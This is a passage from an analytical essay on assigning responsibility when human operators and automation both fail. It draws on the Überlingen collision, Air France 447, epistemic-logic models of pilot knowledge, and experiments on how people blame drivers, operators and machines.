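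The controller both gained and lost informed ability earlier than either crew. According to Ladkin, TCAS issues no resolution advisory to aircraft in level flight that are more than 700 feet apart in height. A normal descent of 1,000 feet a minute covers 700 feet in 42 seconds, so the controller had to tell the Tupolev to descend about 80 to 85 seconds before the collision to prevent an advisory. After that, success depended on whether the advisories agreed with his instruction. They probably would have if he had given it even ten seconds sooner than he did, because the Tupolev would already have been the lower aircraft.

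The controller needed only to study his screen, much as Vasquez needed only to watch the road. But he was busy with another part of his job, while she was looking away from hers.

### Which command to obey

The rules in force did not settle whether the Tupolev crew had to follow TCAS or the controller. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their best judgement. Another ICAO document said pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but the instruction appeared in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. German guidance told pilots to follow advisories unless they could see the other aircraft and judged that no change of path was needed, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A European leaflet put TCAS above the controller, but it had no legal force for either airline.

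The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional one. But it also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. The copilot, who was sitting behind the pilots with no official role, pointed out twice that TCAS was commanding a climb. The first time, the instructor answered that the controller was "guiding us down".

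Ladkin defends the descent more strongly than the BFU does. His "Rational Cognitive State" is everything a person has been able to observe or correctly infer, ignoring limits of attention and memory. This is close to the perfect reasoner of the epistemic models. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing ahead to the left, at ten o'clock. When the controller mentioned traffic at two o'clock, an ideal reasoner might have concluded that there was a third, unseen aircraft at 36,000 feet. Descending towards an aircraft they could see could then seem safer than climbing towards one they could not. On this account, the three parties had incompatible pictures of the situation: the controller knew of no advisories, the Boeing's crew knew of them, and the Tupolev's crew knew of them but also believed there was a third aircraft, which did not exist.

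This is a weak defence of the original decision because the mistaken message came about 16 seconds after the crew had started down and disregarded the advisory. It could justify only continuing the descent. The message also seems not to have convinced everyone in the cockpit. When the instructor asked where the traffic was, nine seconds before the collision, the copilot said it was on the left. Ladkin also lists each crew as not knowing the other's altitude, although their displays showed it and the Tupolev's commander had read the difference as zero. He overlooks the prohibition in the Tupolev's manual when he claims that descending was the only choice consistent with all the required procedures.

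Ladkin's *Technical Note RVS-Occ-02-02* (2002), written within two months of the accident, is about design, and Ladkin says he is not describing how the crew actually reasoned. He argues that any possible scenario the requirements fail to handle is arguably a flaw. His argument therefore needs only the possibility that a common slip by a controller could lead a sensible pilot to act against TCAS.

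His causal argument is more convincing. Many people said after the accident that TCAS had worked perfectly. Ladkin replies with a short proof based on the but-for test:

1. The Boeing descended because its captain followed a TCAS advisory.
2. Without the advisory, he would have stayed at 36,000 feet.
3. Had he stayed there, the Tupolev would have passed below him.
4. Following the advisory was part of the avoidance system's normal operation, so the use of that system was a necessary cause of the collision.

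Ladkin puts the gap in step 3 at about 600 feet, but the BFU's altitudes put it at more than 1,000, which strengthens the proof. The avionics worked as designed, but the avoidance system also includes the crews who must carry out its commands. By the same test, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent were also necessary causes, so the proof establishes that TCAS contributed to the accident but not who was at fault.

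In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller said, unless complying was too dangerous. Ladkin considered this premature. Researchers had proved the TCAS algorithms correct for two aircraft, but not for three, and he drew a three-aircraft encounter that he could not resolve. *A causal model to explore the ACAS induced collisions* (2014) used a formal model to look for such failures in crowded airspace, and illustrated them with a newer version of TCAS.

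That is a good reason to keep an exception for danger, but not to leave the choice open. Under a shared rule, the Boeing's captain can descend safely if he can rely on the other crew to climb, and they can climb safely if they can rely on him to descend. The two crews can then avoid a collision without communicating. ICAO has since told pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

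### Causes, a killing and a trial

The BFU, whose reports do not assign blame, named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against their TCAS advisory. The systemic causes it named were the contradictory rules on TCAS and Skyguide's failure to keep every open workstation staffed at night, including its long tolerance of one controller working alone. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide was the most widely criticised party and accepted the findings about its training and safety management.

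In February 2004, three months before the report came out, Vitaly Kaloyev stabbed the controller, Peter Nielsen, to death at Nielsen's home near Zurich. Kaloyev's wife and two children had died on the Tupolev. A Swiss court convicted him of the killing in 2005, and he was free by the end of 2007.

In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined. The court convicted people who had shaped the controller's working conditions, whereas in the Tempe case only the person at the controls was convicted. Nobody can know whether prosecutors would also have charged Nielsen had he lived.

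The case against Skyguide's management resembles the one against Uber, but the remedy was easier. Skyguide's shortage of controllers might excuse a small roster, but it does not explain why the second controller, who was already on shift and in the building, was resting during the technical work. Keeping him at a workstation would have been at least as safe in any traffic, so failing to do so meets De Giacomo and colleagues' test for inexcusable responsibility. Managers knew that one controller usually worked alone at night, and the planners of the technical work knew that it would put the radar into a reduced mode. Skyguide had a unit for assessing such combinations of risk, but nobody told it about the work.

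## Air France 447: pilots, a misleading warning and an epistemic logic of error

On 1 June 2009, some of the airspeed displays on Air France Flight 447 were wrong for about a minute. The pilots had no conflicting commands, unlike the crews over Überlingen, whose instruments were working. Their Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, climbed to 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

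An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and lose much of their lift. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls mostly raised it.

### From blocked probes to impact

The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and his colleague on the left had more than twice his flying hours.

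Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". Normal law prevents an A330 from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but alternate law removes that protection and leaves the crew with only a stall warning.

| Time after autopilot disconnects | Aircraft | Crew |
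|---|---|---|
| 0 | A displayed speed falls sharply from 275 knots to 60; stall warning sounds twice, briefly | Right-hand co-pilot takes control and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | In alternate law | Left-hand co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law |
| 31 seconds | Left-hand speed display recovers, showing 223 knots | Left-hand co-pilot has noticed the climb and asked his colleague to descend |
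| 46 seconds | Stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds | Right-hand co-pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | Nose-up inputs continue |
| 1 minute 37 | Falling, with the warning still sounding | Captain returns |
| 1 minute 40 | Speeds become invalid and the warning stops | Right-hand co-pilot holds the stick back for about 30 seconds |
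| About 2 minutes 12 | Speeds become valid again and the warning returns | Right-hand co-pilot lowers the nose |
| 4 minutes 23 | Hits the sea | |

At the last recorded moment, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet a minute (108 knots) and moving forward at 107 knots. It was therefore descending at about 45 degrees with its nose pointing 16 degrees up. The pilots could see the nose-up angle on their displays, but the A330 did not show them the angle of attack.

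### Why lowering the nose brought the warning back

The stall warning depends on small sensors that measure the angle of attack. These need enough airflow to work, so Airbus designed the system to ignore them when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms. In alternate law, the rule is roughly:

> Warning = (angle of attack above the threshold) ∧ (at least one measured speed of 60 knots or more)

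Flight 447 eventually fell at such a steep angle that its probes registered very little speed. The second condition was no longer met, and the warning stopped although the stall had got worse. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose past 60 knots and the warning returned. The aircraft was still stalled, but he had begun to do the right thing. A pilot who did not know about the 60-knot limit could easily conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

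This behaviour cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning sounded for 54 seconds before it first stopped, and the right-hand co-pilot was making nose-up inputs for much of that time. The reversal probably did more harm to the captain's understanding, because he returned about three seconds before the warning stopped and had not seen the climb. The BEA thought the repeated stops and starts had certainly added to his confusion.

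### What the crew could infer

The following model is a reconstruction. It treats the three pilots as one agent, except where the captain's absence matters.

| Period | Situations the crew might not have been able to tell apart | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First 46 seconds | True speed normal, somewhat high or somewhat low | Hold a known pitch and thrust |
| 46 seconds to about 1 minute | A stall, or too much speed and a false warning | Lower the nose |
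| About 1 minute to 1 minute 40 | Very few, since the speeds, the warning and the steep pitch all indicate a stall | Lower the nose |
| After 1 minute 40 | Still stalled, or recovering | Keep the nose down even if the warning returns |

The plan for the first period is a uniform strategy, because it does not depend on the true speed. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed uses this plan. The crew set pitch and thrust from memory, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits while they look up more exact values. Blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two. The crew therefore began with informed ability, provided they recognised the problem and remembered the procedure, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such plan.

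When the continuous warning began, the right-hand co-pilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, because the airflow was noisy, the airframe was shaking, and an arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration. Later he said, "I have the impression we have speed." Pilots learn to fear excess speed, but the BEA points out that drag makes it extremely unlikely, or even impossible, for a modern airliner to fly faster than the speeds at which tests have shown it to be free of dangerous vibration. A pilot who knew this could have judged that lowering the nose was much safer, even if he was unsure which problem he had.

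Other displays also gave him reason to raise the nose. A blocked probe makes the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, which looks like a descent. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The bars were indicating a slight nose-up input when the continuous stall warning began. Shortly before that warning, his colleague had tried to help by switching the source of the right-hand speed display. The display had been about to recover, so the switch made it show the wrong speed for longer.

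### Whether the crew should have recovered

Three claims about this crew are easy to confuse: that recovery was possible, that they had enough evidence to work out how to recover, and that a trained crew could be expected to work it out in time.

Recovery was certainly possible at the start, and lowering the nose would still have worked when the continuous warning began. About a minute later the angle of attack was near 40 degrees, and the BEA thought that only an "extremely purposeful crew" that understood the situation could perhaps have regained control. The last moment for effective action was therefore probably between 46 seconds and 2 minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

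The evidence was also sufficient, at least for a perfect reasoner. It was strongest during the about 40 seconds when all three speeds agreed and the warning was sounding. Earlier, the crew could have worked out that the displayed speed was false, because an airliner cannot lose 200 knots in a few seconds. The left-hand co-pilot did recognise that they had lost the speeds.

The third claim is much more doubtful. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so, but that exercise included none of the failure messages that filled their screen on this flight. None of those messages indicated that the speeds were unreliable. The BEA lists stall exercises in the co-pilots' training on a smaller Airbus, in 1998 and 2004. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Neither co-pilot ever mentioned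 the stall warning, and research the BEA cites shows that people under heavy workload can fail to register a sound that conflicts with what they see.

The BEA's human-factors group asked whether a different crew would have done the same. Its best evidence came from crews in seventeen similar incidents. They rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many found the stall warning surprising and tended to disbelieve it. These crews survived, so a trained crew could be expected to survive the loss of reliable airspeed readings even without the procedure. But the incidents are weak evidence of whether an ordinary crew could diagnose a full stall at night with unreliable displays. The case against the right-hand co-pilot is therefore strongest for the first few seconds, when he had only to hold the aircraft steady, and weakens as the situation deteriorates.

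### Inferring ignorance from an action

The models used so far help determine what a person could have done, given what she knew. Agent Safety Logic, which Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe developed for aviation accidents, is instead used to infer what a pilot failed to know from what he did. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach 2018) extends the logic to represent how actions change a situation, and applies it to the first moments of Flight 447's emergency.

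The extended logic has four main operators:

- K*p*: the pilot knows that *p*.
- B*p*: the pilot believes that *p*.
- [*a*]*p*: after the pilot does *a*, *p* is true.
- [*a*, S]*p*: after the pilot does *a* safely, *p* is true.

Each action has a safety precondition, which is a statement of when it is safe. For a hard nose-up input in cruise, Ahrenbach's precondition is that the aircraft is in normal law and that all the instruments show cruising speed. Call this *s*. The proof needs five assumptions:

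1. Whatever a pilot knows is true.
2. Whatever he knows, he also believes.
3. He never believes both a statement and its negation.
4. If he believes something, he believes that he knows it.
5. He acts only if he believes that the action is safe.

The argument then runs as follows. The co-pilot raised the nose hard, so by assumption 5 he believed *s*, and by assumption 4 he believed that he knew it:

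> B*s*, and therefore BK*s*

But *s* was false, because the aircraft was in alternate law. By assumption 1 he did not know it:

> ¬K*s*

Suppose he had known that he did not know *s*. By assumption 2 he would also have believed that he did not know it, while believing that he did. Assumption 3 rules that out, so:

> ¬K¬K*s*

He did not know that the action was safe, and did not know that he did not know. Logicians call this a failure of negative introspection. The nurse could not have this problem, because in her model anyone who does not know something knows that they do not. Ahrenbach checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step, and proved the same result for any action whose safety precondition is false.

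Ahrenbach also derived the rule that a "minimally rational" pilot does not take an action he knows is unsafe. He therefore proposed preventing errors with a cockpit monitor that would detect an unsafe input, infer which readings the pilot had missed, and dim less important readings until the pilot corrected the input.

### Objections to the logic

Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed criticism in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA. They rebuilt the original version of the logic in another verification program and confirmed that its conclusions follow from its axioms. But they found that the axioms did not connect an action to the conditions that made it safe. Their proof would still have been valid if the fact the pilot didn't know had been that today was Christmas Day. Ahrenbach's extended version largely fixes this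 by attaching a precondition to each action, though the analyst still has to choose the right one.

They also argue that a simpler diagnosis was available, namely that the co-pilot falsely believed *s*. This diagnosis doesn't need assumption 4 or any statement about what he knew about his own knowledge. It also suggests a more direct remedy, in which the automation corrects the belief or challenges the action.

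Alves and colleagues call it contrived to leave negative introspection out of the axioms and then blame accidents on its absence. The omission is actually unavoidable given assumption 4. With negative introspection added, a pilot who believes *s* must also know it:

> B*s* → BK*s* → ¬K¬K*s* → K*s*

Every belief would then be true, and no pilot could make a mistake. The problem is assumption 4, which does not allow for tentative belief. The pilot who said "I have the impression we have speed" sounds as if he believed it without being at all sure that he knew it.

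The choice of *s* causes a further problem. Ahrenbach writes that the only explanation for the nose-up inputs is that the co-pilot thought the aircraft was still in normal law. The BEA considers this possible, but suggests that he may also have feared excess speed, followed the flight director or half-remembered a procedure for stalls after take-off. If he heard his colleague say that they had lost the speeds, he can hardly have still believed that every instrument showed cruising speed. Yet in the logic, he holds that belief for as long as he keeps raising the nose.

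Assumption 5 is the hardest to accept for people under stress. The BEA describes how a crew without a plan can become "reactive or even random", and the right-hand co-pilot at one moment applied full thrust, as if responding to a stall, and at another cut it, as if responding to excess speed. A startled pilot may pull back on the stick before he has formed any belief about whether it is safe, or he may do something he knows is dangerous because the alternatives seem worse. In either case the proof does not apply to him. The assumption is more plausible for inputs that last half a minute than for the first few seconds, which Ahrenbach analysed.

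In this logic, pilots can be wrong about what they know, unlike the perfect reasoners usually assumed, but they still draw every conclusion their knowledge allows. A pilot who knows that the plane is in alternate law, and that alternate law removes the stall protection, therefore knows that the protection is gone. The actual co-pilot may have known both facts but not put them together in time.

Alves and colleagues tried a different method, modelling the aircraft and the pilot as two machines that change state step by step. The pilot's beliefs are separate variables that can lag behind the facts. A model checker found a four-step route to a stall. The probes block and the protection switches off. The pilot then notices that the autopilot is off and the instruments disagree. He pulls back because he still believes the protection is on, and the aircraft stalls. They describe the example as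 a trivialisation, and it also leaves out stress and workload. But it identifies the belief that has to change, which is more useful to a designer than a diagnosis of a general failure of introspection.

Neither model shows whether the co-pilot was to blame for his ignorance. Ahrenbach's theorem gives the same result for a pilot who ignored his training and one whose employer never trained him. To distinguish the two cases, investigators have to find out why the pilot did not know.

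### Two French verdicts

The BEA does not assign blame. It described the accident as a succession of six events, beginning with the inconsistent airspeeds. The other five were things the crew did or failed to do, from the nose-up inputs to the failure to recognise the stall. But most of the BEA's 41 recommendations concern other people's work, including training, certification, cockpit design and the supervision of airlines.

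In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found errors of "imprudence" by both companies but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 May 2026 and convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported, and fined each the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person killed. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) quoted Daniele Lamy, who leads the victims' association and lost her son in the crash, as saying that justice had "absolutely been done". Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of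 manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reported that Airbus said it would appeal. No higher court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

The acquittal set a standard that is very hard to meet for decisions made long before an accident. Nobody can show beyond dispute that a better simulator exercise or a clearer message would have saved Flight 447, or that a second operator would have saved Elaine Herzberg. De Giacomo and colleagues' test for inexcusable responsibility sets a lower standard. Training crews with realistic failure messages would have been at least as good as training them without, whatever happened in flight, and the same is true of providing a reliable message that the speed readings had failed. The warning's 60-knot limit is easier to excuse, since removing it could have caused false alarms.

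The word "solely" in the appeal verdict is difficult because the crash would not have happened without the pilots' nose-up inputs, so the companies were not its only cause. The companies could still be the only parties at fault if the pilots did no worse than could be expected of people with their training and displays. Evidence from the seventeen other crews supports that view of the pilots' failure to act on the stall warning, but gives much less support for it in the case of their first nose-up inputs.

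## How people judge operators who fail to intervene

When a person and a machine both fail, members of the public often blame the person more than the machine. The Paris appeal court, by contrast, put all the responsibility on two companies. Psychologists study the public's judgements with vignettes, short invented stories that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or a computer was steering.

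### When the driver and the car both err

The best-known experiments, by Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) and others, use stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver steers, and the other watches and can override. Either can be a person or a machine. In some stories the car is on a safe course until the watching driver steers it into the pedestrian. In others it is heading for the pedestrian and the watching driver does nothing, as in Tempe.

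Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each driver had caused the death. When only one driver erred, they mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both erred, they gave the person higher ratings than the machine in all five studies.

| Study | Participants | Stories | Extra points for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
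| 1 | 786 | Every pairing of human and machine drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | One human and one machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but the effect is very small in the representative sample. Much of the gap in the first study arose because participants were lenient towards the machine. They gave a machine that was driving 68 points when another machine supervised it and 57 when a person did, although it behaved identically. Having the last chance to act made no consistent difference. Coverage of the Tempe crash cannot explain the two largest gaps, because Awad and colleagues collected those data in 2017, before the crash.

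These stories did not vary how able the human driver was to intervene. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) varied this in a study of 250 people. In its story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets an unfamiliar situation and tells the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying full attention, had chosen to use the entertainment system, or had started daydreaming.

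Participants assigned the driver about 65 points more blame than the car and 56 more than its manufacturer. They rated a distracted driver's awareness 31 points lower and treated less aware drivers as less able to take over. Yet they did not blame less able drivers any less or shift the blame to the manufacturer. They blamed drivers who daydreamed about as much as those who chose to read the news.

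An earlier choice would justify blaming the driver who opened a news article, but not the driver who daydreamed, since nobody chooses to daydream. It also wouldn't justify blaming the driver who paid full attention, who still received only about 10 points less blame than the distracted drivers.

### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments found the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however hard the situation was for either.

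Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, found a similar tendency among trial judges. In their scenario, glare from a mirrored building fools either a taxi driver or a driverless taxi's sensors, and the taxi hits a jaywalker who is glancing at her phone. Judges assigned 52% of the fault to the taxi when it was driverless, but 43% to the driver when a person was driving. In a separate study, judges also awarded more for pain and suffering when the taxi was driverless.

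These results are compatible with Awad and colleagues' because nobody was supervising the driverless taxi. People seem to judge a machine more harshly when it acts alone than when a person was supposed to be watching it. A study by Liu and Du is harder to reconcile with this pattern. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that their participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more, even in semi-autonomous cars. But according to Rachlinski and Wistrich, those experiments compared crashes caused by automation with crashes caused by people, which is different from a case where both failed.

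People assign some blame even to a person who has no controls. Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people held occupants of fully driverless cars responsible because they expected occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car.

### Where the machine's share goes

Several studies from 2026 extend the question beyond cars. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,800 people to consider a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. The effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations and appeared even when participants imagined being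 the human member. They seemed to reason that the AI had less freedom to act on its own judgement.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that people can also hold the human less responsible. Their 300 participants read about a legal recommendation that turned out badly. As the AI did more of the work and the human reviewer had less power to change the result, participants' rating of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87 on a seven-point scale. The study's records are incomplete, and Liu and Li cannot say why they dropped 18 of the 318 responses.

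If the result holds, observers excuse a person whose job gives her little power to intervene, but not one who formally has full power and whose attention lapses. This puts operators at a disadvantage, because in principle they can nearly always press the brake or abort the missile.

Assigning blame is more complicated in law because a machine cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors cases in which generative AI had caused harm and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Thirty-six percent of the jurors gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

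Three jurors had started with the same division, and their second answers show the possibilities:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company absorbs the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user gain, company's share falls | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

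The victim's or user's share of the blame rose in 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI. Much of this was proportional scaling, and only 27% showed a larger rise than scaling alone would produce. The users had prompted the AI but did not supervise it as a safety driver does, so the result applies to operators only by analogy.

Small shifts in blame can matter a lot in court. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver with 67% of the fault, like George McGee, would recover nothing for his own injuries in most states.

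### Calculating a person's share

Blame ratings record opinions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead calculate how much a person contributes to what a human-machine system does. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If *Y* is the machine's recommendation and *X* is what the person does:

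> Responsibility = H(*X*|*Y*) ÷ H(*X*)

H(*X*) is the uncertainty about the person's action before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's responsibility is 0 if the recommendation fully determines her action and 1 if it has no effect on it.

Suppose a display recommends firing half the time and holding fire half the time, and the operator follows either recommendation nine times out of ten. Her action then has an entropy of one bit, and:

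> H(*X*|*Y*) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47
>
> Responsibility ≈ 0.47 ÷ 1 = 47%

If she overrode the display only once in a hundred times, her responsibility would be about 8%. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share of responsibility is often low even when she makes the final decision. The measure reflects how independent she is of the machine, not how well she uses it. An operator who ignored the display and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who always did the opposite of what it recommended would score 0.

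Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the calculation with behaviour. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors, judging from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified the item. Half the students had rectangles that were easy to tell apart, which made them accurate inspectors, and the rest had harder ones. Every student worked with both an accurate computer and a less accurate one.

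| Inspector | Computer | Calculated for an ideal inspector | Measured from choices | Students' own rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The calculation was inaccurate only for weak inspectors with a good computer. They relied too much on their own judgment and would have done better by following the light. Their ratings of their own responsibility still closely followed the measured pattern, and they rated another person in the same position similarly. So people who had used the system gave the human less responsibility when the machine was better, unlike Beckers and colleagues' participants, who only read about a crash. But the inspectors were not judging a death, which may explain the difference.

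The formula averages over many decisions, so nobody can calculate it for a single accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) therefore proposes two other measures, one for how much information the person contributed and one for how reasonable her choice was given what she knew. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably score fairly well on reasonableness but low on contribution, since almost everything they knew about the track came from the Patriot system.

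### Judging after the outcome

Anyone who judges an accident knows how it ended. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had read that the British won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, compared with about 34% among those who did not know the result. The bias persisted when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

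Kamin and Rachlinski tested for hindsight bias in judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. They told others that the city had not paid and a flood had followed. The evidence was otherwise the same, but 57% of this second group found the city negligent.

Professionals show a closely related bias, judging the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in cases that differed only in how badly the patient was hurt. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent.

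Roese and colleagues, in *The Propensity Effect* (2006), found more hindsight bias when people watched computer animations of traffic accidents than when they read written descriptions. But viewers whose animation stopped just before impact thought a crash more likely than viewers who had seen it happen, apparently because the vehicles already seemed bound to collide. Footage can also mislead people in the operator's favour, as the dark dashcam video from Tempe did.

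Building an epistemic model partly protects against hindsight bias, because the analyst has to write down the histories that did not happen. But the analyst still chooses those histories after learning what happened.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern of wrongly holding a person responsible when they had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The reassurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine makes this easier, because it implies that this person could have prevented the harm.

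The term "moral crumple zone" implies that a person's blame exceeds the control she had, so heavy blame alone is not enough for it to apply. It fits McGee poorly, since he knew his car would not stop at the junction. Rafaela Vasquez is a harder case, because Uber had given her a job that few people can do well for long.

The legal counterpart is a liability sink, an operator who absorbs liability for a machine's output. The idea fits criminal law better than civil claims. Most operators have little money, so injured people have good reason to sue the company instead. Prosecutors don't have this incentive, and a case against one person is usually simpler than one against a corporation. Insured professionals, such as doctors who approve a computer's recommendation, are more exposed to civil claims.

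### The case for holding operators to their duty

Blaming the operator is often fair. A safety driver is paid to watch the road, and other people's lives depend on her doing it. She knows beforehand that the work will be dull. The buyer of a car with driver assistance accepts a similar duty. Jurors who found for Tesla in a Los Angeles case took this view. One juror, quoted in CarExpert's *California jury finds against plaintiff in Tesla Autopilot case*, said that Autopilot "never confessed to be self pilot". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Carrier Management (2023) that two such verdicts showed that juries still treat the human in the driver's seat as "where the buck stops".

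Another argument for punishing operators is deterrence, since an operator who might go to prison has a stronger reason to put her phone away. Awad and colleagues describe the risk that drivers will stop correcting the machine's mistakes if they learn that people will blame it instead of them.

But deterrence works only on things people can choose. It supports punishing an operator who brings a video to work, but not one whose mind drifts after half an hour of empty road. It also depends on the chance of being caught. Some of Uber's operators used phones despite the threat of dismissal, perhaps because the company rarely checked. Companies respond to liability at least as readily as individuals do, so deterrence also supports holding them responsible for giving people a job that most will eventually do badly.

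Accepting pay for a duty doesn't make the duty possible to perform. An employer who has read the research on vigilance also knows more about the risk than the applicant who signs the contract. The operator's consent is therefore a weaker reason to hold them responsible for failing to pay unbroken attention than for breaking a simple rule about phones.

### What experiments can say about a verdict

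Participants in these studies spend a few minutes on a story that tells them who made a mistake, whereas investigators and courts have to establish that, often over months and with expert help. They also answer narrower questions than how much the operator is to blame, such as whether she consciously disregarded a substantial risk. A 2.6-point gap in average ratings is therefore almost useless for predicting how a jury will decide after weeks of testimony.

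Training offers little protection, though. The anaesthetists were judging their own specialty, and Rachlinski and Wistrich's trial judges leaned the same way as laypeople when judging driverless cars. The judges, however, were assessing a taxi with no human driver, and none of these experiments tested accident investigators judging a supervised system.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when driver and car both fail. The Florida verdict fits this only in part, since the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee but also imposed punitive damages on Tesla. Nobody can tell whether the 67% was biased, because the experiments reveal bias by comparing groups, and no other jury heard the same evidence with a second person steering instead of the automation.

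An inquiry could still borrow their method by asking some of its experts to assess the operator's choices from a timeline that ends before the harm and does not reveal the outcome. Roese and colleagues' result suggests ending the timeline well before the impact, while several outcomes still seem possible.
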